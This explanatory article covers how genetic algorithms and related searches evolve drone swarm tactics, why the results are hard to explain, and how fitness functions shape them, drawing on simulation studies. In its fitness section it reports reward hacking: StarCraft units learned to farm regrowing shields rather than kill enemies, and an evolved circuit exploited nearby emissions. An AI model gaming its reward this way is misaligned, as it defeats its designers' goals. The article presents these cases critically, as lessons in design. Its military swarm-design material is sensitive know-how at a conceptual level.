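# Evolved swarm tactics: how genetic algorithms breed them, and why their designers may be unable to explain them

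## What a drone swarm is and what it means to evolve its tactics

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that carry out a task together, each acting mainly on what its own sensors detect and what nearby drones broadcast. No pilot steers the individual vehicles and, in the pure case, no central computer does either. Engineers can write the rules each drone follows themselves, or they can have a computer evolve them. To evolve the rules, a program generates many candidates, tests each one in simulated combat, and builds the next batch from those that scored best. Nearly all the published work on evolving tactics has been done in simulation, and the resulting tactics can be hard to explain.

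Take five small drones guarding a fuel depot. Each has a camera and a short-range radio that gives it the positions of nearby drones. Each also carries a control policy, which is the rule that turns what a vehicle senses into what it does next. Here the policy has three parts: move toward the depot, move away from friendly drones, move toward any intruder in view. Each part yields a direction. The drone multiplies each direction by a number (a weight), adds up the results and flies along the sum:

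velocity = *w*₁ × (toward depot) + *w*₂ × (away from neighbours) + *w*₃ × (toward intruder)

When there is no intruder, the five drones settle into a rough ring around the depot, although nothing in their policy specifies a ring. *Swarm Engineering*, an article from the optics and photonics society SPIE, describes the same effect in wolves hunting a moose. Sauter, who designs swarm tactics for air and ground vehicles, explains that if each wolf moves toward the moose and away from the other wolves, the pack encircles it. Engineers call this emergent behaviour, meaning group behaviour that nobody wrote into any single vehicle's rule.

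Now an intruder approaches from the north. The two drones that can see it leave the ring to chase it. Their neighbours are no longer pushed from that side, so they drift into the gap and close the ring again. The chase and the closing of the ring together make up the swarm's tactic. A tactic in this sense is the behaviour that results when the vehicles follow their control policies against an opponent, and it can change for reasons that have little to do with the policies. With better cameras, for example, all five drones might see the intruder and chase it north, leaving the depot open to a second intruder from the south.

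### Why swarms are hard to design by hand

The depot ring is one of the easiest problems in swarm design, but a policy that solves it for five drones can fail for a dozen. A few of the drones may end up hovering over the middle of the depot, depending on how the push between drones weakens with distance.

In *Evolutionary Inversion of Swarm Emergence Using Disjunctive Combs Control*, Ewert, Jepson and colleagues split the difficulty into two problems. The forward problem is to predict what a group will do from the rules its members follow. The inverse problem is to find rules that produce a desired group behaviour. They illustrate the forward problem with puzzles. In one, a crowd of agents is scattered over a floor, and each agent picks two others at random, then keeps moving to place itself between them. The puzzle is to predict what the crowd will do.

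If each agent in a crowd picks two others and tries to stay between them, the crowd contracts. Every agent is always heading for a spot inside the crowd's outline, so the outline can only shrink. The agents gather at a fixed set of points, or at a single point if their choices link every agent to every other. There can be several points because, for example, three agents that pick only one another collapse to a point of their own. Changing only the order of the three agents in the rule makes the crowd scatter. Each agent still picks two others, but now calls one its protector and the other its aggressor, and tries to keep the protector between itself and the aggressor.

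Ewert and colleagues remark that the link between a rule and its result can become clearer once somebody has identified the result. This is true, but it helps little when a designer needs to know the result before the drones take off.

The inverse problem, finding rules for individual drones that produce a chosen group behaviour, is harder because there is no formula to invert. A designer who wants the depot ring to hold against two simultaneous intruders can guess a policy, simulate it, watch it fail and guess again. According to *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots* (2024), designers typically work this way because they state the mission for the group but must program the robots individually, and no general method connects the two. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) also finds that general design principles are still missing. It adds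 that researchers who study simple simulated systems mostly discover emergent behaviours by playing with the rules, and work out the causes afterwards. Engineers have to start from the behaviour they want and look for rules that produce it.

Designing a drone's rules by hand quickly becomes impractical. Suppose a drone takes four sensor readings and sorts each into five levels, from very near to very far. A rulebook with an entry for every combination of readings needs 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 entries. With *K* sensors and *N* levels, it needs *N* to the power *K*, so each added sensor multiplies the number of entries by *N*. Ewert and colleagues avoid this by letting each sensor contribute to the movement separately and then combining the contributions, much as the depot drones do. This reduces the count to *N* × *K*, or 20 in this case. Twenty settings are still a lot to tune by eye, because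 each choice can only be checked by simulating a fight, and the same settings score differently from one fight to the next depending on chance differences in the starting positions.

Other robots in the area add a further unknown. *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots* describes an experiment in which "shepherd" robots had to move "sheep" robots into set arrangements. The sheep ran fixed software, and the automatic design process had to discover how they would react while producing the shepherds' software. The resulting software performed better than the baselines. An enemy swarm is a harder case because its operators will be trying to counter the tactics.

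### The evolutionary loop

*Designing robot swarms* (2024) describes the usual solution, which is to turn design into an optimisation problem. The engineer specifies what may vary and how to measure success, instead of writing the rule. For the depot, the three weights may vary, and the measure might be how long the drones keep intruders away during a simulated raid. A genetic algorithm is one way to search for good weights.

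The list of weights is called the genome (or chromosome, in some papers). The program starts with a population of genomes made of random numbers, most of which produce poor guards. It loads each genome into the five simulated drones, runs the raid, and scores the outcome with a formula called the fitness function. In selection, the program chooses which genomes to copy, favouring those with higher scores. Crossover combines parts of two parents into a new genome, for example the depot weight from one and the intruder weight from the other. Mutation randomly changes a few numbers. The new genomes form the next generation, which the program scores in the same way.

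The loop uses only scores, so neither the program nor the engineer needs to know why a genome did well. The search is not guaranteed to find the best policy. A genome can be a list of weights for simple urges, but it can also hold the connection strengths of a neural network, in which case the method is called neuroevolution. It can also hold the branches of a behaviour tree, a diagram of conditions and actions that a drone works through to choose its next move.

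Reinforcement learning, the method behind many well-known game-playing programs, can produce the same kinds of policy by adjusting a policy using rewards earned during play. If a drone earned a point each time it turned an intruder back, reinforcement learning would make the actions that led to those points more likely. A basic genetic algorithm keeps the policy fixed for the whole raid and uses only the total score. This wastes information about which manoeuvres helped, but it lets the algorithm handle missions whose only clear result comes at the end, such as whether the depot survived.

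The name "particle swarm optimisation" causes more confusion, because it refers to a search method that need not involve robots. Each "particle" is a candidate list of numbers. As the search runs, each particle moves partly toward the best list it has found so far and partly toward the best that any particle has found. Ewert and colleagues used this method, with 80 particles, to find rules for simulated predators and prey. Some of the resulting prey sacrificed themselves by drawing predators away from the group. The researchers call the process evolutionary, and it does score and improve candidates over repeated generations, but it has no parents or crossover. The results are therefore good evidence that a search guided by scores can find surprising swarm tactics, but weaker evidence about genetic algorithms in particular.

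### From genetic algorithms to combat models

The American computer scientist John Holland developed genetic algorithms in the 1960s and 1970s as a general way of searching for solutions. In the early 1990s, researchers still wrote the behaviours of robot groups by hand, as Mataric did for her Nerd Herd of 1994. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (2017) describes how researchers then took up automated design in the hope of handling more complex problems. Evolutionary robotics, which breeds robot controllers and sometimes robot bodies, also developed in the 1990s. Most of this work is "off-line" in the review's terms, meaning that the designers finish the control rules before they deploy the robots.

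Military modelling started from a different place. Ilachinski, in *EINSTein*, a chapter on the combat simulator of that name, begins with the equations that the British engineer F. W. Lanchester introduced in 1914. If *R* and *B* are the sizes of the red and blue forces, then in the simplest case

d*R*/d*t* = −α_B *B*  and  d*B*/d*t* = −α_R *R*

In these equations, each side loses troops at a rate proportional to the size of the other, with α standing for how effectively the other side fires. Ilachinski objects that the equations leave out both the positions of the troops and human decisions. The first omission makes them unusable for studying how tactics evolve, because a force without positions has no flanks and therefore no manoeuvres to evolve.

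The alternative came from the US Marine Corps. Fredlake and Wang (2008) recount in *EINSTein Goes to War* that Marine officers looked for new scientific ideas of military use in 1994 and found the study of chaos and complexity. Paul Van Riper, the general who took over the Corps's combat development command in 1995, later approached Andrew Ilachinski at CNA, a research organisation that works for the Navy and Marines. The first product was ISAAC, which Ilachinski's *A Concise user's Guide to ISAAC-FL* describes as a "toy model" of land combat. Its successor, EINSTein, had a built-in genetic algorithm. In both, simple agents move about a battlefield and fight. Each agent in EINSTein has a "personality", a set of weights for moving toward or away from friends, enemies and flags, and the depot drones work on the same principle.

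Ilachinski's *Artificial war* (2004), a book on this research, has a full chapter on "Breeding Agents", with four experiments, and an earlier section on using genetic algorithms for tank strategies. Schaller and Pryor (2003), in *Developing Close Combat Behaviors for Simulated Soldiers Using Genetic Programming Techniques*, set out at Sandia National Laboratories to breed behaviours for attacking and defending a compound. In genetic programming, the genome is a small computer program. Price, in the master's thesis *Evolving Self-Organized Behavior for Homogeneous and Heterogeneous UAV*, evolved behaviour for swarms of unmanned aircraft that search for targets able to shoot back. These aircraft combine weighted rules for keeping formation and for dealing with targets. A NATO lecture paper on evolving self-organised UAV swarms builds on that thesis.

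### A bred pincer attack

In one of Ilachinski's experiments, a blue force of 100 agents defended its flag against 50 red agents. The blue agents wandered at random near their starting positions until a red agent came within sensor range. Ilachinski first ran a red force with ordinary settings he chose himself. It attacked in a tight cluster, and blue dispersed it easily. He then used the genetic algorithm to breed red forces that would get as many agents as possible close to the blue flag within a time limit. After 30 generations, the best red force split into two roughly equal groups, regrouped out of the defenders' sight, and struck from two sides at once. Over 50 runs, an average of almost 80% of the bred force got close to the flag, compared with fewer than three agents from the first force.

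The comparison overstates the pincer's advantage. Ilachinski says he had not tuned the first force for any mission, so it does not represent a competent human plan. His table of settings also shows that the algorithm could change more than behaviour. Unhurt agents in the bred force could sense and fire out to 8 units, while the defenders and the first red force could sense out to 5 and fire out to only 3. Some of the improvement must come from this longer reach, but the experiment can't show how much. The agents are also notional ground troops on a grid, and Ilachinski recommends the model for building understanding, not for making predictions.

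Nobody told the red agents to form a pincer, and one is hard to find in their settings. An uninjured agent gives the enemy flag a weight of 65, its own flag −70 and injured comrades 46. Once injured, it avoids injured comrades (−86) and heads for healthy enemies (95). The other settings in Ilachinski's table are similar weights and some thresholds for when to cluster, advance or fight.

A tactic is opaque when its designers cannot tell from the control policy what the swarm will do or why that works. The table gives the bred force's weights for friends, enemies and flags, and a reader would be unlikely to guess the pincer from those numbers alone.

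## How an evolutionary run produces a tactic

The loop that produced Ilachinski's pincer is simple enough to work through on paper with four genomes. A real run repeats the same steps with thousands of genomes and millions of simulated battles.

### One generation by hand

This invented example uses the depot drones and their three weights. The program has simulated 20 raids with each of four genomes and counted how often the depot survived.

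| Genome | Depot | Neighbours | Intruder | Raids survived | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 6 of 20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 11 of 20 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4 of 20 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 9 of 20 | 0.45 |

The program first copies B, the top scorer, unchanged into the next generation. This step, called elitism, keeps the best genome from being lost during breeding.

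New genomes take the other three places, and each needs two parents. To choose a parent, the program holds a tournament, in which it draws two genomes at random and keeps the one with the higher score. Suppose it draws A and D, then B and C. D and B become the parents, although D is not the best genome available. Over many draws, B would win half the tournaments, D a third, A a sixth and C none. Larger tournaments favour high-scoring genomes more heavily.

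Single-point crossover cuts both parents at the same place and joins the front of one to the back of the other. A cut after the first weight gives the child D's pull toward the depot and B's other two weights, which makes (0.5, 0.6, 0.8). A random mutation then lowers the intruder weight from 0.8 to 0.6, so the finished child is (0.5, 0.6, 0.6). It will be drawn to intruders a little less strongly than B is. The program must simulate another 20 raids to find out whether that helps. Two more children complete the generation, and the loop starts again.

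### A published run

*Building Large-Scale Drone Defenses from Small-Team Strategies* (Douglas, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) applies this loop to teams of defending drones. The simulated battlefield is flat and open, with one target in the middle. Attackers start at random points around the target and approach it along wave-shaped paths. A collision between a defender and an attacker destroys both. The defenders win if they destroy every attacker before any reaches the target, so outnumbered defenders almost always lose.

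The genome has one gene for each defender, and each gene has three entries:

*g* = (*H*, *W*, *P*)

*H* names a heuristic, which here means a short ready-made program for flying one drone. *W* is the drone's starting position. *P* is a setting whose meaning depends on the heuristic. For example, it can specify which zone the drone should guard.

The evolutionary search could choose from 11 heuristics. One makes a defender fly straight ahead, and another makes it chase an allocated attacker. "Predictive Interception" steers it towards the point the attacker will reach if the attacker keeps flying straight. "Threat Level Assessment" sends it after attackers that are close to the target and approaching it fast. Several others make it patrol around the target in circles, figures of eight or assigned zones.

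Douglas and colleagues wrote some heuristics themselves and got others from large language models. They gave several versions of ChatGPT and Gemini the simulation's code, asked for defensive strategies, and then asked for programs to carry some of them out. They had to correct errors in the programs and convert them by hand to run on graphics processors. One heuristic written by ChatGPT-4.1 divides the area around the target into five slices and assigns the drone to one of them. If attackers enter the slice, the drone heads for a point 70% of the way from a fixed spot in the slice to the attacker nearest the target.

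Douglas and colleagues argue that evolutionary selection neutralises any bias in the language models, because only heuristics that work in simulation survive. I agree with half of this argument.

Selection can discard a bad heuristic but cannot supply a manoeuvre that neither the researchers nor the language models proposed. The run can reveal which combinations of known manoeuvres work together, and from which positions.

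For each pairing of team sizes, the program starts with 1,024 random genomes. Every genome fights 128 simulated battles, called episodes, and its score is the share it wins. The best 20%, about 205 genomes, pass into the next generation unchanged. The program breeds the rest through tournaments of two, with single-point crossover 70% of the time and a mutation rate of 0.1. Crossover cuts between genes, so a child inherits some defenders whole from one parent and the others whole from the other. The run lasts 128 generations, which gives

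1,024 genomes × 128 episodes × 128 generations = 16,777,216 episodes.

The total falls to about 13.4 million episodes if the program reuses the scores of genomes it copies unchanged. The study covered 40 pairings, from one to five attackers against one to eight defenders, so full runs for all of them would take more than 500 million episodes even at that lower total. This is practical only because the simulation is simple and the heuristics take little computation.

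With four defenders against four attackers, the best random genome won 29% of its battles, and the best evolved genome won 88%. The average win rate of the top tenth of the population rose from 2% to 79%, which is stronger evidence of progress because it does not depend on a single genome. With five on each side, the best win rate rose from 20% to 69%, but the top tenth still averaged only 20%, perhaps because the good genome appeared late and had little time to spread.

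### How luck gets into the scores

A win rate measured over 128 episodes is an estimate. If a genome's true win rate is *p* and it fights *n* episodes, the typical size of the chance error, called the standard error, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a genome that truly wins half its battles (*p* = 0.5), the standard error over *n* = 128 battles is about 0.044, so it will often score 0.46 or 0.54. In the invented depot example, with 20 raids per genome, the standard error is about 0.11, so B's lead of 0.10 over D could easily be chance.

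These errors tend to inflate the winner's score, because a lucky genome is more likely to come top than an unlucky one. If all 1,024 genomes had a true win rate of exactly 0.5, the best score among them would typically be about 0.64. In real populations, true win rates differ, which usually makes the effect smaller, but the best score still tends to be too high.

In *PhysicsGP*, Cranmer and Bowman bred rules for picking out signs of the Higgs boson in particle-collision data. One winning rule's final score was about three standard errors above its own average on other samples of the same size. A given rule had roughly a 0.1% chance of being that lucky, but a run tries thousands of rules. In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) evolved chains of small language models that write code, and found that scoring each candidate only once inflated the results by 5–7%. Neither study involved drones,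 and the size of the effect will differ from task to task.

Luck cannot explain a rise from 0.29 to 0.88, though it could explain a difference of a few hundredths between two good genomes. Douglas and colleagues do not report re-testing their winning genomes on new episodes.

Running more episodes makes the scores more precise, but halving the standard error takes four times as many. Reducing it to 0.01 at a win rate of 0.5 would take 2,500 episodes per genome, or about 330 million for the whole run. With a fixed amount of computing time, more precise scores mean fewer candidates. Cranmer and Bowman advise that the search tolerate an error about as large as the smallest improvement worth noticing, and that the final winner be chosen on a large new sample.

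Other measures need less computation. *Behavior-based Neuroevolutionary Training in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a method that re-tests the current champion and any challenger whose single score beats the champion's average. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) evolved controllers for two simulated wheeled robots that had to find food. Every genome in a generation faced the same six episodes, so none got easier starting positions than its rivals. The episodes changed with each generation, which makes it harder for a genome to survive by suiting one set, but also makes scores from different generations hard to compare.

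Re-testing can even harm the search. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) analyzes simple algorithms mathematically and finds that they cope better with noise if they never re-score a parent. When a parent has an undeservedly high score, a genome that deserves the score is usually only a small change away, and the search can still find it. Re-scoring adds the risk that a good parent has an unlucky re-test and a worse child replaces it. The analysis covers much simpler problems than drone combat, so it doesn't settle how to run a swarm search. Designers also still need fresh episodes to report how good the winner is. *Resolving Anomalies in the Behaviour of a Modularity Inducing Problem Domain* (2021) uses noisy scores for selection but compares the results using a separately computed fitness.

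### Where the plain algorithm failed

Douglas and colleagues applied the genetic algorithm that had worked for four defenders directly to large teams, but it barely improved on random genomes. They then built a staged method that assembles large teams from small ones and refines the result. The table gives the win rate of the best genome under each approach.

| Attackers | Defenders | Plain algorithm | Assembled teams | Assembled and refined |
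|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 26 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 45 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Douglas and colleagues blame the number of possible teams. There are 11⁴, or 14,641, ways to assign 11 heuristics to four defenders, and about 10³¹ ways to assign them to 30. Many of these are the same team in a different order, but the starting positions and settings multiply the count.

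The scoring probably made things worse. A team that stops 19 of 20 attackers loses the battle, exactly like a team that stops none, so both get the same score. When nearly every genome scores close to zero, selection has almost nothing to work with. (What a score should reward is a large subject in its own right.)

### Building large teams from small ones

The staged method begins with the small-team runs already described. They produce a stock of good genomes and a table of win rates, *P*(*r*, *b*), for *b* defenders against *r* attackers.

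The next stage divides a large attack into small groups and assigns some of the defenders to each. It treats the groups as separate battles, so the estimated chance of winning overall is the product of the chances of winning each one:

*V* = *P*(*r*₁, *b*₁) × *P*(*r*₂, *b*₂) × … × *P*(*r*ₖ, *b*ₖ)

With ten defenders against eight attackers, one plan sends seven defenders against five attackers and three against the other three. Multiplying the best win rates from the small-team runs gives this plan a value of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. A plan that sends five defenders against four attackers, four against three, and one against one is better, with a value of 0.97 × 1.00 × 0.99, or about 0.96. The program finds the best plan by dynamic programming, which solves each smaller division once and stores the answer for reuse. Computing time therefore grows far more slowly with team size than if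 the program checked every division from scratch.

Multiplying the sub-teams' win rates overestimates the full team's win rate. Twenty attackers make ten pairs, so 30 defenders can send three against each. The best three-defender teams beat a pair at a rate that rounds to 1.00, so the formula predicts an overall win rate of at least 0.95, but the best assembled team won only 0.69 of the time. Attackers do not arrive in separate pairs, and defenders from two sub-teams may go after the same attacker while another gets through. The small-team win rates are also the best of many noisy scores, and multiplying ten of them compounds any overstatement.

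For this reason the third stage tests the plans in full-size battles. It draws several good small-team genomes for each part of the plan, joins them into complete teams and simulates the whole engagement. The fourth stage uses the results to correct the rating of each small-team genome:

new rating = *K*/(*n* + *K*) × old rating + *n*/(*n* + *K*) × average win rate in large battles

Here *n* is the number of times the small team has appeared in the large simulations, and Douglas and colleagues set *K* to 200. Suppose a small team has a rating of 0.95 but the large teams containing it win only 45% of the time. After 50 appearances its rating falls to 0.85, and after 200 it falls to 0.70. The program then assembles new teams using the corrected ratings, and the cycle repeats.

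Douglas and colleagues write that this refinement improves performance in every scenario, but their figures show no gain when there are three defenders for every two attackers. With 20 attackers and 30 defenders, the best win rate was 0.69 before refinement and 0.66 after it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Refinement helped more when there were fewer defenders per attacker. With 20 attackers and 26 defenders, the average win rate of the top tenth of teams rose from 0.23 to 0.45.

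### Why whole genomes could be reused but single genes could not

The staged method copies each small team intact into the larger one. Douglas and colleagues also tried picking individual genes from the successful small teams and combining them freely. They describe the results as "markedly poor", though they give no figures. A gene that looked good in its original team could do harm when the program used it too often, while a seemingly weak gene could be essential when combined with the right others.

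The depot drones suggest why. A drone that chases every intruder is useful while four others stay in the ring, but five such drones would leave the depot unguarded. The chaser's gene scored highly partly because of what its teammates did, and copying the gene into another team does not copy their behavior.

The refined teams were fairly simple. In battles between 10 attackers and 15 defenders, two heuristics, Predictive Interception and Threat Level Assessment, dominated the refined teams' best genomes, while the plain algorithm's best genomes mixed nearly all the heuristics. Removing the four least common heuristics from the available set made almost no difference, but performance dropped sharply when the researchers also removed the most common one.

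The study has no human-designed team for comparison, an omission that this simplicity makes hard to excuse. Its only baselines are random teams and the plain genetic algorithm. Douglas and colleagues say that no comparable published baseline existed at this scale, but they could have made one. A designer could have assigned one of the two dominant heuristics to half the defenders and the other to the rest, spaced them all evenly around the target, and measured the win rate. The 0.66 is evidence that the staged search beats the plain search, but the study doesn't show whether either beats a competent designer.

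The conditions also make defense easier. The attackers follow scripted paths and never react to the defenders, so they are far easier to face than opponents that evolve in response. Every defender has the exact position of every other drone, and the flight model has no random disturbances. Predictive Interception depends on knowing where an attacker is and where it is heading, so it would probably work less well with poor sensors or against attackers that dodge.

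### Other kinds of genome

Giving each defender its own gene makes the genome grow with the team. A common alternative is to evolve one policy and load it into every drone, as in the depot example. The genome then stays the same size whether the team has five drones or fifty. The drones can still behave differently, because each one senses different surroundings.

The simplest shared policy is a short list of parameters. It is quick to search, but the formula that uses the parameters limits what can evolve. For example, no setting of the three depot weights will make a drone remember where an intruder went after it left the camera's view.

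Program trees leave more of the design open. Richards, Whitley and Beveridge (2005), in *Evolving Cooperative Strategies for UAV Teams*, evolved trees for ten simulated drones that had to search an area while avoiding or surviving various hazards. It was a search mission with no fighting back. Every building block in their trees yields a direction and a distance, so any branch can be attached anywhere. One example tree amounts to this rule: if the nearest teammate is within one sensor width, fly away from it; otherwise head for the nearest unsearched spot, unless the turn is too tight, in which case turn away from that spot. (Fuzzy trees, a related encoding, replace yes-or-no tests with matters of degree.)

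Crossover in this scheme replaces a random branch of one tree with a random branch of another, and mutation replaces a branch with a newly generated one. Trees tend to grow as crossover attaches large branches to the tips of other trees. Richards and colleagues limited this by replacing any tree more than ten levels deep with a new random tree.

On the two easier missions, the evolved trees came close to the shortest possible search time. The hardest mission had an irregular search area beside a no-fly zone and took at least about 20 minutes of simulated time. With the largest population, the best scores ranged from about 21 to 29 minutes across runs. Judging a method by a single run can therefore be misleading, even when the run's scores are accurate.

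Neural networks leave the most for evolution to determine, and a genetic algorithm can breed their connection weights like any other list of numbers. Montes-Gonzalez evolved networks of 1,768 weights this way, with 48 genomes over 150 generations. Larger networks often need a different procedure.

### Evolution strategies

In *Model-Based Stochastic Search for Large Scale Optimization of Multi-Agent UAV Swarms*, Fan, Theodorou and Reeder (2018) evolved an attack by 50 simulated fixed-wing aircraft on a base guarded by 20 quadcopters. Every attacker used the same neural network, with more than 70,000 weights. The network received the aircraft's own state, the five nearest friendly and five nearest enemy aircraft, and the direction and distance of the two bases. It output a direction to fly, and separate hand-written code took over whenever a collision was imminent.

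They used a method called evolution strategies, which has no crossover and keeps a single policy instead of a population. At each step, the program makes many copies of the policy, adds different random noise to the weights of each copy, and scores them all. It then moves the original weights toward the noise that scored well:

θ_new = θ + α × (1 / (*N*γ)) × Σ *w*ᵢεᵢ

Here θ is the list of weights, *N* is the number of copies, εᵢ is the random noise for copy *i*, and γ sets the size of the noise. The value *w*ᵢ depends on how copy *i* ranked against the others, and α sets how big the step is.

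In an invented example with one weight, the weight starts at 0.5, γ is 0.1 and α is 0.02. One copy has noise of +1, so its weight is 0.6, and the other has noise of −1, so its weight is 0.4. If the copy with the higher weight wins, its *w* is 1 and the other's is 0. The sum is 1, dividing by 2 × 0.1 gives 5, and multiplying by 0.02 gives 0.1, so the weight moves from 0.5 to 0.6. With 70,000 weights, the same calculation adjusts all of them at once.

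Fan and colleagues used 300 noisy copies per step, and training took two days on a machine running 244 parallel threads. The aircraft came to form a V and approach the base quickly. Some then dived into it while others fought the quadcopters. The method clearly outscored the cross-entropy method, a search procedure that learns only from its better candidates. Fan and colleagues suspect that the cross-entropy method does worse because it discards so many of its samples.

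Fan and colleagues' simulation was more demanding than the one Douglas and colleagues used because it included wind, limited sensing and a chance that shots would miss. The defenders still followed a fixed script, spreading out over the base and then firing at the nearest enemy, and the attackers outnumbered them five to two. Fan and colleagues did not test a human-designed attack under the same conditions.

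## How the fitness function shapes what evolves

Ewert and colleagues built a simulated game called Bullies and Dweebs, in which bullies chase dweebs around a square playground and kill them by touching them. The bullies' behaviour stayed fixed while a search program looked for a control policy that would keep the dweebs alive. Under the policy it found, one dweeb at a time acts as a decoy and eventually dies while the others get away.

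Each dweeb measures its distance from the nearest bully, the nearest fellow dweeb and the centre of the playground, and can move toward or away from each. A separate response curve links each distance to each movement, with heights from 1 (move toward) to −1 (move away). The search sets each curve's height at distances 0, 1 and 2, and straight lines join the three points. For example, the curve linking distance from the bully to movement toward or away from it might have heights of −1, 0 and 0.5. A dweeb 0.5 from a bully is then halfway between the first two points, so the curve gives −0.5 and the dweeb backs away at half strength. With three distances, three movements and three heights per curve, a policy is a list of 27 numbers, and every dweeb uses the same list.

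The score adds up the number of living dweebs, *d*, at each of 2,000 time steps:

*C* = *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*₂₀₀₀

This is the same as adding up how long each dweeb lives. The table compares three invented tactics for ten dweebs.

| Tactic | What happens | Score | Shortest life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter | Bullies catch one dweeb every 100 steps | 5,500 | 100 |
| Share the danger | Every dweeb lives 1,300 steps | 13,000 | 1,300 |
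| Decoys | Bullies catch one decoy every 300 steps | 14,300 | 300 |

With decoys, six dweebs die at steps 300, 600 and so on up to 1,800, which adds 6,300 to the score. The other four survive all 2,000 steps and add 8,000. Nobody asked for sacrifice, but summing lifetimes rewards it whenever one dweeb's early death lengthens the others' lives by more than it shortens its own. A score based on the shortest life would prioritize sharing the danger. Engineers may be willing to treat drones as expendable, but they should know that they are doing so when they add up survival times.

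The decoys also depended on how the bullies moved. In this version of the game, a bully ran quickly toward a distant dweeb and slowly toward a near one, so a dweeb could stay just ahead of it for a long time. When Ewert and colleagues made the bullies' speed independent of distance, the sacrifice was less dramatic. The dweebs gathered in the centre, scattered when attacked, and returned while the bullies chased a few of them.

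The search used particle swarm optimisation, which is not strictly a genetic algorithm. A genetic algorithm using the same score would also favour decoys if it found them.

### Team credit and individual credit

Decoys can evolve in this game because all the dweebs share one policy and are scored as a group. If each dweeb had its own genome and score, selection would favor those that hung back over the decoys. Working out how much of a team's result to credit to each member is called the credit assignment problem.

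Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, compared team compositions and levels of selection in simulated teams of ten small wheeled robots. The robots had to push tokens to one side of an arena. A robot could move a small token alone and earned one point for doing so. A large token needed at least two robots, and every member of the team earned one point for it, including those that had not helped. With six small tokens and four large ones, a team could earn at most 6 + (4 × 10) = 46 points, 40 of them from the large tokens.

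Waibel and colleagues evolved teams of ten robots to collect small and large tokens. Some teams had ten copies of one genome and others had ten different genomes, and the researchers bred from either the best teams or the best individual robots. They ran each combination 20 times for 300 generations. When robots with different genomes were selected individually, they collected most of the small tokens but very few of the large ones. A robot that helped with a large token earned no more from it than a teammate that didn't help and could collect small tokens in the meantime. Teams of identical robots concentrated on the large tokens and scored higher.

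Selecting whole teams did not solve the mixed teams' problems, because good genomes could end up in bad teams and bad genomes in good ones. In another experiment with only large tokens, Waibel and colleagues gave five points to each of the two robots that moved a token, instead of one point to all ten. In mixed teams, breeding from the best individuals now worked better than breeding from the best teams, but teams of identical robots still did best. Waibel and colleagues suggest that a robot in a mixed team has a harder job because it must coordinate with nine different partners that change every generation.

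This is a good reason to load one policy into every drone and score the swarm as a whole. However, the study left out tasks that reward specialisation, and guarding a depot may be one of them if some drones should chase while others stay. Douglas and colleagues evolved defence teams with a different gene for each drone, but one genome held the whole team, so selection could keep a chaser together with the guards that made it useful.

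### Scoring the outcome or the steps toward it

Douglas and colleagues scored only complete wins, which gives selection little information for distinguishing better candidates from worse ones while almost all of them lose. Kaiser (2022) calls this a bootstrapping problem in *The Predicting Swarm*, a dissertation on evolving robot swarms.

One remedy is to measure the outcome more finely. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the programs that score well. The problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. Scoring arrangements by the distances between cylinders gave faster and more successful searches than counting the cylinders that touched.

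A drone designer could similarly score teams by the share of attackers they stop, but this can change which team ranks first. Suppose one team always stops 19 of 20 attackers, and another stops all 20 in 60% of battles and only 10 in the rest. The first team scores higher, 0.95 to 0.80, but it never saves the target, so its win rate is 0 and the second team's is 0.60. The share of attackers stopped is a useful measure early in a run, when no team wins, but it is the wrong basis for choosing the final team.

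Designers can also reward steps that normally lead to success, such as closing in on an intruder. Kaiser warns that this restricts the search to the kind of solution the designer already had in mind. The reward for a step can also be so large that the goal no longer matters. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the combat game StarCraft II. Researchers rewarded a team of units for damaging enemy health or shields, and some enemies had shields that grew back. The units learned to leave those enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover, and damage them again. If an enemy has 100 points of health and 100 of shield, killing it at once earns 200, while stripping its shield three times earns 300, and the units can keep going.

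The StarCraft units were trained by reinforcement learning, but Dharna and colleagues also describe an evolutionary case, published by Bird and Layzell in 2002. Bird and Layzell wanted to evolve an electronic circuit that produced a steady 25 kHz signal. They rewarded any output, so that early circuits had something to build on, and gave further credit for the right frequency and a steady rhythm. The winning circuit scored almost perfectly by acting as a radio receiver, amplifying emissions from nearby computers rather than generating the signal itself.

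### Several aims in one number

A swarm usually has more than one aim, such as protecting the depot, losing few drones and saving ammunition. The simplest way to combine these into one score is to multiply each result by a weight and add up the products. Ewert and colleagues did this in another game, where rabbits try to reach a hole guarded by foxes. At each of 2,000 steps, the score adds 10 for every rabbit that has escaped and 1 for every rabbit still alive in the open.

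The weight of 10 determines how much danger is worth accepting. If a rabbit hides for the whole game, it earns 2,000 points. If it instead dashes for the hole at step 200, it either escapes or dies, earning 200 points for the time before the dash, plus 18,000 if it escapes. On average, dashing scores higher than hiding when the chance of success is above 10%. With a weight of 2, the chance would have to be above 50%. A designer who picks 10 because escape seems "much more important" than survival has also chosen to accept a risk of death of almost 90%.

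A program can instead keep the aims separate. It discards a candidate only if some rival does at least as well on every aim and better on at least one. The survivors might range from a cautious defence that loses no drones to one that loses more but stops nearly every intruder. Somebody still has to choose among them, but can first see what they would give up with each one.

### Rules of conduct as prices or prohibitions

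A weighted sum works badly when a requirement is a rule. Suppose the depot drones must stay out of a corridor used by civilian aircraft. The designer scores each policy as the percentage of raids the depot survives, minus a penalty for each incursion into the corridor. The table shows the scores of three invented tactics under three sizes of penalty.

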